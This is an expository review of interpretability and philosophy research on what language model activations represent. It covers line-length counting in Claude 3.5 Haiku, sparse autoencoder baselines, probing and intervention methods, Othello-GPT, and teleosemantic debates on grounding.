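One of the best-documented variables found with learned features is the number of characters since the last line break. Many emails, court rulings and code files have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines end. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones, at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

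The task is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens, and its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the width of the lines. In one prompt, the lines had at most 50 characters and the current one had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line had to end. To predict the line break, the model needs the current character count, the line width and the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

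The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million features. They averaged each feature's strength at every character count and found ten features with smooth, hill-shaped profiles. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so only the first of the two is active at 40 characters, while both are active at 50. The ranges get wider as the count rises. The count can be determined from the ten features' relative strengths, but not from any single feature.

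The activations themselves have a simpler structure, a continuous curve. The researchers found it by averaging the model's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The curve twists through six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. The directions of the ten features are spaced along this curve, and combining neighbouring ones reproduces it with slight kinks.

A linear probe also predicts the count, with an R² of 0.985. The probe can do this if the count increases overall along some direction, which can be true of a curve that also bends through other dimensions. The high R² therefore doesn't show that the model uses a single direction.

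Gurnee and colleagues say a curve works better than a straight line partly because it is more precise. If the counts were evenly spaced along a line from zero, the point for 150 would be 150 times as far from zero as the point for 1. The model rescales its activations to a standard length between steps, which would remove much of that difference. On a curve, all 150 points can be at similar distances from zero, with neighbouring points still far enough apart to distinguish. Giving each count its own dimension would also achieve this, but it would use 150 dimensions instead of six.

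The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. It does this with attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones and that compare two vectors by multiplying and adding. If the count i and the width k were positions along single directions, the result would be proportional to i × k. That is 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, which leaves 8 characters, and also 2,100 for a count of 30 and a width of 70, which leaves 40. Suppose instead that counts and widths are points on a circle, at angles ci and ck for some small constant c. If a head rotates the counts by an angle cm before comparing them with the widths, the result is

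cos(c(k − i − m)),

which is largest when m characters remain, whatever the width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the researchers found heads that shift it along itself in this way, each by a different amount. One of these heads alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, while several together can distinguish them.

There is also evidence that the model relies on the curve, because replacing the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. The tracking isn't exact, and a classifier trained to read the count from early activations was typically off by about five characters.

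It can also fail in unusual conditions. The string "@@" marks positions in listings of code changes, where a count may need to start from somewhere other than a line break. When the researchers put it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects, and the most disruptive mostly came from code.

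The environment for this variable is the text in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's early layers to perception, with tokens as the only sense data. The length of a line doesn't depend on the model's activations, just as the level in a tank doesn't depend on the fuel gauge, and it can change with every token. Like the board in Othello, it can be computed exactly from the prompt, so researchers can generate unlimited test cases and know the right answer to each. A study this thorough would be much harder to do on a variable like the harmfulness of a request.

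The study is good evidence that learned features can help researchers find variables they wouldn't have thought to label. The team began with ordinary probes and made little progress, because they hadn't separated the count from the width and didn't expect the width to be represented only at line breaks. They discovered both facts by looking at the features. Judging from their examples, dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic text with known counts.

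T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for open models. The best linear probes for the count had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.85 in Qwen3 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78% of line breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Pythia model with 410 million weights got 64% right and the much larger GPT-2 XL got only 20%. T-Tech suspects that training data does, which would fit Dalla Riva's argument that models keep the distinctions that help them predict their training text.

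T-Tech also found hill-shaped features in Gemma and Llama, and the automatic labels often missed their role in tracking position. But every line in its tests had a limit of 150 characters, so the characters used and remaining always added up to 150. A feature that is strongest at 62 characters used could therefore be tracking the 88 remaining. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two counts because they varied the line width.

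### Random networks and random directions

A feature can be easy to interpret even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features and used the labels to judge which words in new passages would activate those features. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

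The control removes information about which word the network received. That information also lets probes on random networks succeed, and an autoencoder can use it to find features for individual words. One feature in an untrained Pythia was active for "papers", whether the passage was about abrasives or vehicle documents. Because this feature does track the word "papers", Heap and colleagues' result is compatible with the claim that features track variables. However, it undermines the inference that a feature with a high score tracks a variable the model learned to compute.

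Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers in trained models but not in random ones, a difference the automatic scores had missed. The features for line length pass a stricter version of this test, because the same word can occur at any point in a line and no single token determines the count.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each direction in the dictionary had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Labels for these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for features from ordinary training. Interventions on these features changed specific facts in the model's output about as cleanly, scoring 0.73 compared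 with 0.72 for ordinary training.

Training can still adjust these directions considerably, so they are only partly random. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the intervention score fell to about 0.6. The encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what matters for tracking. With the encoder fixed at random instead, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

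One result did hold up under full randomisation. When the researchers picked the single best feature for a concept such as a profession or a sentiment, fixed random directions matched trained ones in some settings, both with an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues found a more serious problem in an experiment with artificial activations. They built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The TopK design recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a version where all directions were equally common. So good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains the right directions,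 and it is most likely to lack rare variables. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself, and propose that any new design should have to beat the randomised versions by a clear margin.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

If learned features correspond closely to the variables a model tracks, they should make it easier to train accurate classifiers, especially with little data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a news headline appeared on the front page. For each task they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, trained a classifier on them, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations.

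The classifiers built from features did better than ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets. They had no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for features when it used their activity over a whole passage, not only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the features' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole passage.

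This is strong evidence against using these features as detectors when good labels are available. It's weaker evidence about what the features track, since a probe can adjust its direction to the exact task, while a learned feature comes from training that never involved the task. This independence from the task's labels occasionally helps. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it conflicted with many labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models, by majority vote, judged many of the disputed labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than a probe trained on the faulty labels, although the probe's conflicts with the labels had exposed the same problem.

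The two methods also work well in sequence. In the line-length study, learned features suggested that the model was counting characters. The researchers could then label every token with its exact count and train probes to measure how precisely the activations tracked that count.

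## Whether the model uses what it tracks

A probe can recover a feature from an activation even if the rest of the model doesn't use that feature. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see how this affects the output.

Watching what a system does isn't enough to tell whether it uses a representation. Yetman gives the example of a driver called Maha, whose partner asks her on her way home to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she arrives without them, she may still have had a perfect map but met a closed road.

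### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns widely held philosophical conditions on representation into tests for language models. She divides a model at one layer. The earlier layers turn the input into an activation, which the later layers turn into an output. She asks what it takes for the activations at that layer to represent a property during a particular task. For example, the property might be whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the task might be choosing the verb.

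| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs |
| Use | The model uses this information to perform the task | Reducing the information, and changing nothing else, makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about the property | Correcting a wrong activation, and changing nothing else, makes the output better |

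The first test is ordinary probing, with the usual controls. The second is harder because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. If g(a) is the probability distribution that a probe g computes from an activation a, and a′ is the changed activation, then the change reduces the information only if

H(g(a′)) > H(g(a))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. For example, a probe that gives 99% to "singular" has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that gives even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. Harding suggests that plausible stand-ins are linear and no larger than they need to be, though she treats both constraints as open to revision. Researchers can't train every such probe, so she recommends training several and treating them as a sample.

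"Changing nothing else" is also hard, because one activation carries information about many properties. Suppose an intervention on number also scrambles the information about which words belong together. The model might then get the verb wrong because it can no longer identify the subject, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it had been using number. Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. In practice, researchers can check only the properties that appear in a plausible explanation of the behaviour. They can also compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

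In a revised version of the paper, Harding adds that the output must get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" after "The man with the children". Erasing its information about grammatical number should move these towards even odds. If the model instead gave 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its predictions might be worse, but it would still correctly favor the singular verb.

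Her example for the third criterion is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suspicion was probably right.

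### What Yetman leaves out

For Yetman, a state must carry exploitable information and help cause robust behaviour to count as a representation. These conditions are close to Harding's first two criteria, but Yetman objects to tying representation to a task. His map of Toronto helps explain how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and it equally helps explain his trips between any other two points in the city. Saying only that the map represents the streets for one trip would miss most of what it explains.

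That describes well what researchers would like to establish, but each experiment covers only the tasks it tests, and Yetman concedes much of this. He discusses how BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, tended to accept any conclusion made up of words from the premise. This shortcut works on common datasets but fails on one designed to defeat it. He concludes that whether behaviour is robust depends partly on the task and the environment. He also allows that a state may represent something in one context and not in another, like a sculpture used as a paperweight.

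The remaining difference is mostly about how much to claim. Harding's version suits a single experiment, while Yetman's broader claim needs several experiments. For instance, if erasing a model's representation of grammatical number disrupts its verb agreement, researchers could check whether it also disrupts the choice between "it" and "they".

Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion because the accuracy of a representation explains success or failure only together with how the system uses it. Someone who misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost. A driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right.

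These cases are a problem for Harding's test more than for her criterion, which requires only that a state can be wrong. The highway driver's map is wrong about the side streets, but the test would miss this error because correcting it wouldn't improve her driving. In Harding's revised version, misrepresentation only typically worsens performance, which allows for cases like the highway driver's. So if a correction doesn't improve the output, that is only weak evidence that the original state was right.

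Yetman also points out that knowledge is representational even though nobody can know something false. But a person who knows where her car is may be in the same internal state after someone steals it, and that state is then wrong. So this example doesn't show that a representation could be immune to error. Without the criterion, Yetman's conditions could count a state as a representation even if nothing would ever make it incorrect, but the possibility of error was the main reason for wanting something stricter than correlation.

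### Erasing, swapping and steering

The simplest intervention removes information. Suppose a linear probe determines the subject's number from an activation's score along a direction w of length 1. Researchers can subtract that part of the activation:

a′ = a − (w · a)w.

Every activation now has a score of zero along w, so the probe can't tell singular from plural. Other directions may still carry the information, so researchers commonly train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from a model's activations, and Millière and Buckner report that this directly impaired the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects.

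Erasure can remove too little. As Harding notes, the method's own developers showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover a property after they had erased it from every linear probe. It can also remove too much. If another property has the direction v, erasing w lowers an activation's score along v by

(v · w)(w · a),

which is zero for every activation only if the two directions are at right angles. An activation of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so a model that tracks more properties than that can't keep them all separate. A useful comparison is therefore to erase the same number of random directions and see how much damage that does.

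In a swap, researchers run the model on two inputs, such as "The key near the door" and "The keys near the door", and copy an activation from one run into the other. If replacing the activation for "key" with the one for "keys" changes the next verb from "is" to "are", something in that activation influences the verb's number.

The copied activation is one that the model really produces, which is an advantage over erasure. But it carries everything else about the word too, so the result is informative only if the two inputs differ in little besides the property of interest. Such pairs are easy to write for grammatical number but much harder for the sincerity of a promise, for example. The result also depends on where the activation is copied. Copying the last token's activation at the final layer always reproduces the other run's prediction, because the model computes its prediction from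 that activation alone. The study of line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced only the six dimensions that carried the character count.

Harding also points out that swapping in the model's state from a different sentence is a poor way to test for misrepresentation. The test needs to show what the model would do if its state were right about the original sentence. A swap shows this only if the model represented the other sentence correctly and represented everything else about the two sentences in the same way.

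The third method, steering, shifts an activation along a direction v:

a′ = a + αv,

where α sets the size of the shift. It needs no second input. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Yetman describes a similar result for a feature related to brain sciences. When researchers fixed it at a high value, the model's choice of the most interesting science changed from physics to neuroscience.

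Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the bridge feature. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits the feature's label. But it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so it is much weaker evidence about what the feature does at the strengths it reaches in ordinary operation.

Instead of choosing a direction in advance, researchers can use a probe to find the shift. They move the activation in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the probe's loss for the value they want:

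a ← a − η∇<sub>a</sub>L(g(a), z),

where z is the desired value, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changing what other probes predict, so that the procedure itself tries to leave other properties alone.

### A plural verb for a singular subject

Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Millière and Buckner explain how to test whether the model misrepresented the subject's number. Researchers first need evidence from other sentences that a probe can predict the subject's number from the activations, and that erasing this information disrupts the model's choice of verb form. Then they apply the probe to the activation that led to the error.

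If the probe classifies the activation as "singular", the model had the right information at that layer and the mistake arose elsewhere. If the probe classifies it as "plural", the researchers shift the activation until the probe's answer is "singular", while keeping other information intact. If the model then writes "is", the plural state probably caused the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner call this defeasible evidence of misrepresentation.

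At least two other explanations would fit the same result. The probe may have learned to detect the number of the nearest noun, which is the subject in simple sentences like "The key is". In "The key to the cabinets", the nearest noun is "cabinets", so the state would correctly represent that noun as plural, and the model's mistake would be to use that number for the verb. To rule this out, researchers can train and test the probe on sentences in which the two nouns differ in number.

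The state may instead indicate the number of the verb that the model is about to write. Correcting the state would still fix the verb, but the error would be a step towards the wrong output rather than a mistaken record of the subject. The model's choice of pronoun could help to distinguish these possibilities. In "The key to the cabinets fell", the verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects. If the state records the subject's number, shifting it should still influence whether the model refers back to the key as "it" or "them".

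### Othello-GPT

Researchers have carried out every step from probing to intervention on Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was given to the model as a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can move. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

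To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%. Yetman takes this as strong evidence against the view that the model looks up its moves in a stored table of sequences.

The probes that recovered the board with an error rate of 1.7% were nonlinear. On a network with random weights, such probes were wrong at least 25% of the time. Linear probes on the trained model were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer.

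The researchers tested whether the model used this information by changing one square at a time. Suppose that, on Black's turn, a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can move to the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the intervention changes the state for the white disc to "black", that row has no disc left to trap, so the model should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

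The researchers changed the activations in small steps guided by the probe, then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. An illegal move among the top N always displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 cases. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

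Li and colleagues had to make the same change in several layers for it to persist. In one example, when they changed the disc's colour in a single layer, the next layer restored the original. They got the best results by intervening on five layers in turn.

The same technique shows which squares matter to a particular prediction. For each square, the researchers measured how much changing its state lowered the probability of the model's preferred move. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if good moves depend on more of the board. Because these changes occur "in an expected way", they are better evidence that the models use what they track than a general fall in performance would be.

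### A linear reading of the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes recover the board almost perfectly when the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Earlier linear probes failed because they used the labels "black" and "white", and their failure had suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated form.

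This worked because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players with the colours exchanged, so the model can use one procedure for every turn if it tracks ownership relative to the current player. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and Black is moving, or if neither is true, and a linear probe can't detect whether two conditions match.

The new labels also made the interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector per square to the activations, with no repeated steps. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' method. When they shifted the activations for a square towards "empty", as if nobody had played there, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

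They also found that the model uses more than the board. At each layer, they checked whether the probes had all 64 squares right and whether the model's final step, applied early to that layer's activation, already gave the legal moves. In the second half of the game, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board was. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so the model may have a quicker method that doesn't need the whole board.

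The board still had an effect in late positions, where the intervention reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the model combines several mechanisms, or that it makes a rough prediction and then refines it using the board. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. The model may stop computing the full board because it no longer needs it, or it may have learned the quicker method because the board is hard to compute.

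### One board or many local rules?

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including much larger ones such as Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and finds that the models learned very similar features of the board. This makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of one small network. But these findings are evidence that the models track the board, and don't show that the larger ones use that information as Othello-GPT does.

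Millière and Buckner count Othello-GPT as a "world model" in a minimal sense, because it has internal states that mirror the structure of the board and its success depends on them. They doubt that it meets a stronger standard, which requires a single, coherent representation of the board. They cite work from 2024 suggesting that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. One such rule might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then the disc on B4 has probably been flipped. This rule is sometimes wrong, but many such rules together could produce the right board almost every time.

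The interventions fit well with the idea that the model uses local rules. They changed one square at a time, and whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running through the square where it is played, so local rules could produce all the right changes. The success on impossible boards fits too, because local rules would apply to them as to any other board. A system that represented the whole board, with all the constraints on how a game can develop, might well have treated those boards as mistakes.

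Othello-GPT still represents the board. The 2024 work concerns how the model works out the state of each square, while the interventions concern how it then uses that state. A person could fill in a map from hundreds of unreliable rules of thumb and still navigate by it. The local rules do give reason to doubt that the model will stay accurate when they conflict.

There is also no evidence that the model uses its board to plan by playing out future moves. This isn't surprising, since random games don't reward planning.

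### How a causal test can mislead

An intervention may have no effect even though the model uses the information. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a kitchen fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only the lightning would not have saved it. He suggests running the model repeatedly and removing one possible cause each time. But if neither removal makes a difference, it's also possible that neither was a cause, so researchers need to remove both together. If Li and colleagues had changed only one layer of Othello-GPT, they might have concluded that the model made little use of its representation of the board.

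The opposite mistake is to find an effect when the model doesn't use the information. Harding warns that an intervention can push an activation far from its usual values, causing odd behaviour that can grow worse with each layer. She suggests examining the prediction at each later layer, as Nanda and colleagues did for other purposes, so that fewer layers separate the change from the measurement.

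Keeping the shift small doesn't fully solve the problem, because an intervention can activate a pathway that the model never uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but the later layers ignore it and get that information from somewhere else. The second is zero for every real sentence, but a value above zero would make the later layers produce a plural verb.

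A probe that adds the two numbers will classify every sentence correctly. Adding (1, 1) to a singular sentence's activation, (−1, 0), shifts it along the probe's direction to (0, 1). The probe's score is then 1, the same as for a real plural sentence, and the verb becomes plural. Both tests succeed, although the model does not use the number that carries the information.

Copying the whole activation from a plural sentence would expose the problem, because the second number would stay at zero and the verb would stay singular. Copying only the part along the probe's direction also produces (0, 1), so it would not expose the problem. It therefore helps to check whether real inputs ever produce activations that resemble the altered one in all dimensions, not only the one the probe measures.

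Researchers can use an approach called causal abstraction to test whether a model implements a whole algorithm. They propose an algorithm and map its variables to the model's activations. They then change the activations and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm's output would if the matching variable changed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such work assumes a linear mapping, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. If researchers allow any mapping at all, the test is uninformative because almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm.

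The reason is similar to the one for distrusting very flexible probes. Suppose every input produces a different activation. A complicated enough mapping could then contain a table listing the value that the algorithm's variable should have for each activation. For each change to the variable, it could also select an activation that happens to produce the required output. The experiment would succeed, but the mapping would be supplying the computation that the researchers attributed to the model. Even with simpler mappings, several different algorithms can fit the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note, citing earlier work.

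Using only linear mappings avoids this but may miss information that the model encodes in another way. Whether an encoding counts as linear also depends on how researchers describe the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a perfect model of physics whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but encodes squared distance linearly, and squared distance appears in Newton's law of gravity.

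This problem doesn't weaken the evidence from Othello-GPT much, because a mapping that uses a fixed vector for each square has little capacity to work out the rules of the game itself. But Nanda and colleagues could use such a simple mapping only because they had found the right labels.

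## What a tracking state is about: the world, text or human belief

Othello-GPT relies on a state that varies with the colour of a disc, but the same state also varies with the list of moves, and we can't tell by intervening on it which of the two it is about. Philosophers call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at both flies and bees, so its detector is a more reliable sign of "a fly or a bee" than of a fly. If the detector's content were whatever it indicates most reliably, snapping at a bee would not be a mistake. We could explain away any other error by adding its cause to the content.

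The most influential solution is teleosemantics, which bases a state's content on what the state is supposed to do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this idea of function with the heart. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped past animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. Hearts also make noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise didn't help animals survive. A heart that makes noise but doesn't pump is therefore failing. In the same way, a detector can have the function of indicating flies even though other things also set it off.

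### Four accounts of the frog

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's appeal to a learning period doesn't solve the problem. A frog that met only flies while learning would still have snapped at a bee if one had come by, so its detector arguably carried information about flies or bees all along. In 1988 Dretske proposed instead that learning makes a state control some movement because of what the state indicates, and that indicating this then becomes the state's function. Wu (2026) replies in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that this presupposes a system already organised so that learning can give its states such a role. Wu's objection concerns how representation begins, so Dretske's proposal could still explain what a particular state is about.

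Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the state. The frog's tongue and stomach helped it survive only when the tongue caught food, so the detector's content is roughly "food there". If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the detector has misrepresented the pellet as food.

Karen Neander determines what a state represents by looking at the mechanism that produces it. Evolution favoured detectors that respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her account that is what the frog's detector represents. A pellet is small, dark and moving, so the detector represents it correctly, even though it doesn't feed the frog. The detector would misrepresent something large or motionless if it fired in response to it.

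Nicholas Shea starts from an outcome that a system produces reliably and that evolution or learning has reinforced, such as getting food into the stomach. A state gets its content from whichever of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves this outcome. The relation can be a correlation, as in the frog, or a match in structure, as in a map.

All four accounts allow a state to be wrong, but they disagree about which cases are errors. None requires the state to be right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal can benefit from a predator detector that gives many false alarms, because a false alarm does little harm and a miss may be fatal. A state in a language model could likewise represent statements as false even if most of the statements that activated it were true.

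### Three candidates for one latitude score

Suppose a direction in a model's activations gives higher scores to more northern places. The scores vary with latitude, but also with the words that occur near each place's name, because people write about snow, daylight and neighbouring towns. They vary as well with what those people believe about where the places are. For a city like Lyon, these three usually agree. To separate them, we can imagine a village for which they don't, and whose score is too high for its true latitude:

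| Why the score is too high | If it is about latitude | If it is about text | If it is about belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old survey put the village too far north, and everyone copied the mistake | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Writers often joke that the village is in the Arctic, but nobody believes it | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Researchers can't use a probe to decide between these readings, because they choose its labels. This village will count as an error if they train the probe on true latitudes, but not if they train it on the latitudes given in documents. Intervening on the score doesn't help either, because if a lower score makes the model describe the village as warmer, that fits all three readings.

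### The vector grounding problem

Whether a language model's states can be about anything outside text is a new version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to more symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them stand for. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, though it computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

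"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes the relation between a representation and what it refers to from four other things that researchers call grounding. A representation of "dog" can be linked to images of dogs, to other words, or to a database of facts about dogs, and two speakers can make sure they mean the same thing by the word. Each of these either connects one representation with another or assumes that the representations already refer to something. On this account, a state is about dogs only if it carries information about dogs and has the function of doing so.

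They think models easily meet the information condition. People who had seen dogs wrote about them, and this text shaped the models. The chain from dogs to models is indirect, but so is the one from enriched uranium to most people, who know of it only from what others have said. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that such links are no different from many of our own.

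Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is less confident. He notes that people often use words when the things they name are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a serious problem for a state that is supposed to track the speaker's surroundings. It matters less for a state that tracks latitude, which has to vary from one city to another but needn't indicate that any city is near.

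The function condition is harder to meet. Grindrod grants that training might give a model functions, but doubts that these functions are directed at things in the world.

### Does training select only for predicting tokens?

One argument for this doubt goes as follows:

1. A state is about something only if its function is to carry information about that thing.
2. A model's states get their functions only from training.
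3. Training preserves a state only if it helps the model predict tokens.
4. Whether a prediction is correct depends only on the text.
5. Therefore, a model's states are about text and nothing else.

Teleosemanticists accept that content requires function, though Yetman's conditions for representation don't include it. The claim that functions come only from training is less certain. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may also give an artificial system functions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a prompt can do so temporarily. They cite a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the three numbers that encode each colour on a screen, then asked for the numbers for other names. The colours determine the right answers. However, the model's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, so it is debatable whether anything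 in this case counts as selection.

A token prediction is, by definition, right or wrong depending on the text. But the claim that training preserves only what helps to predict tokens could hold only for pre-training, because post-training also rewards responses for being helpful or accurate.

Even for a model with no post-training, the conclusion doesn't follow. Natural selection preserves a trait only if it helps animals leave descendants, yet the frog's detector is about flies or food, not about descendants. A state can help achieve one thing by carrying information about another. Millière and Buckner call the contrary inference the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

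Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that although a model's proximate function is to predict tokens, it can have further functions that it performs by predicting them. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world, so a model that tracks those states can predict text more efficiently. Suppose latitude affects 200 kinds of sentence, about such things as snow, crops and the length of winter days. A model that stored each kind separately for 1,000 towns would need 200,000 entries, but one that stored a latitude for each town and a rule for each kind of sentence would need only about 1,200. Pre-training therefore puts pressure on a model to find the latitudes.

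This explains well why models track features of the world, but it doesn't show that their states are about the world. If we moved the village and left every document unchanged, the same training run would produce exactly the same model. The frog's case is different. Flies affected its survival directly, by feeding it, so a frog surrounded by pellets that looked exactly like flies would starve. The village affects training only through what people wrote. If an old survey misled all the writers, the most efficient thing to store is the wrong latitude.

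*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from teleosemantics. It argues that, after pre-training, a model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together. That may be too narrow a description of what pre-training selects for, since Othello-GPT tracks the positions of discs, which aren't counts of how often two moves occur together. It seems more accurate to say that pre-training favours states that track whatever best explains the text. In Othello this is the board itself, because the moves completely determine the position. For the latitude of a village, which people learn from surveys that can be wrong, it may be a mistake that everyone shares. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer their argument from pre-training only tentatively and for limited domains, with board games as the clearest case.

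### Truth or the rater's opinion

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies mainly on post-training. Developers usually train a second model to predict how people will rank answers, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, its function is to carry information about the facts. The state can have this function even if the model gets many answers wrong, because the facts now determine which answers count as errors.

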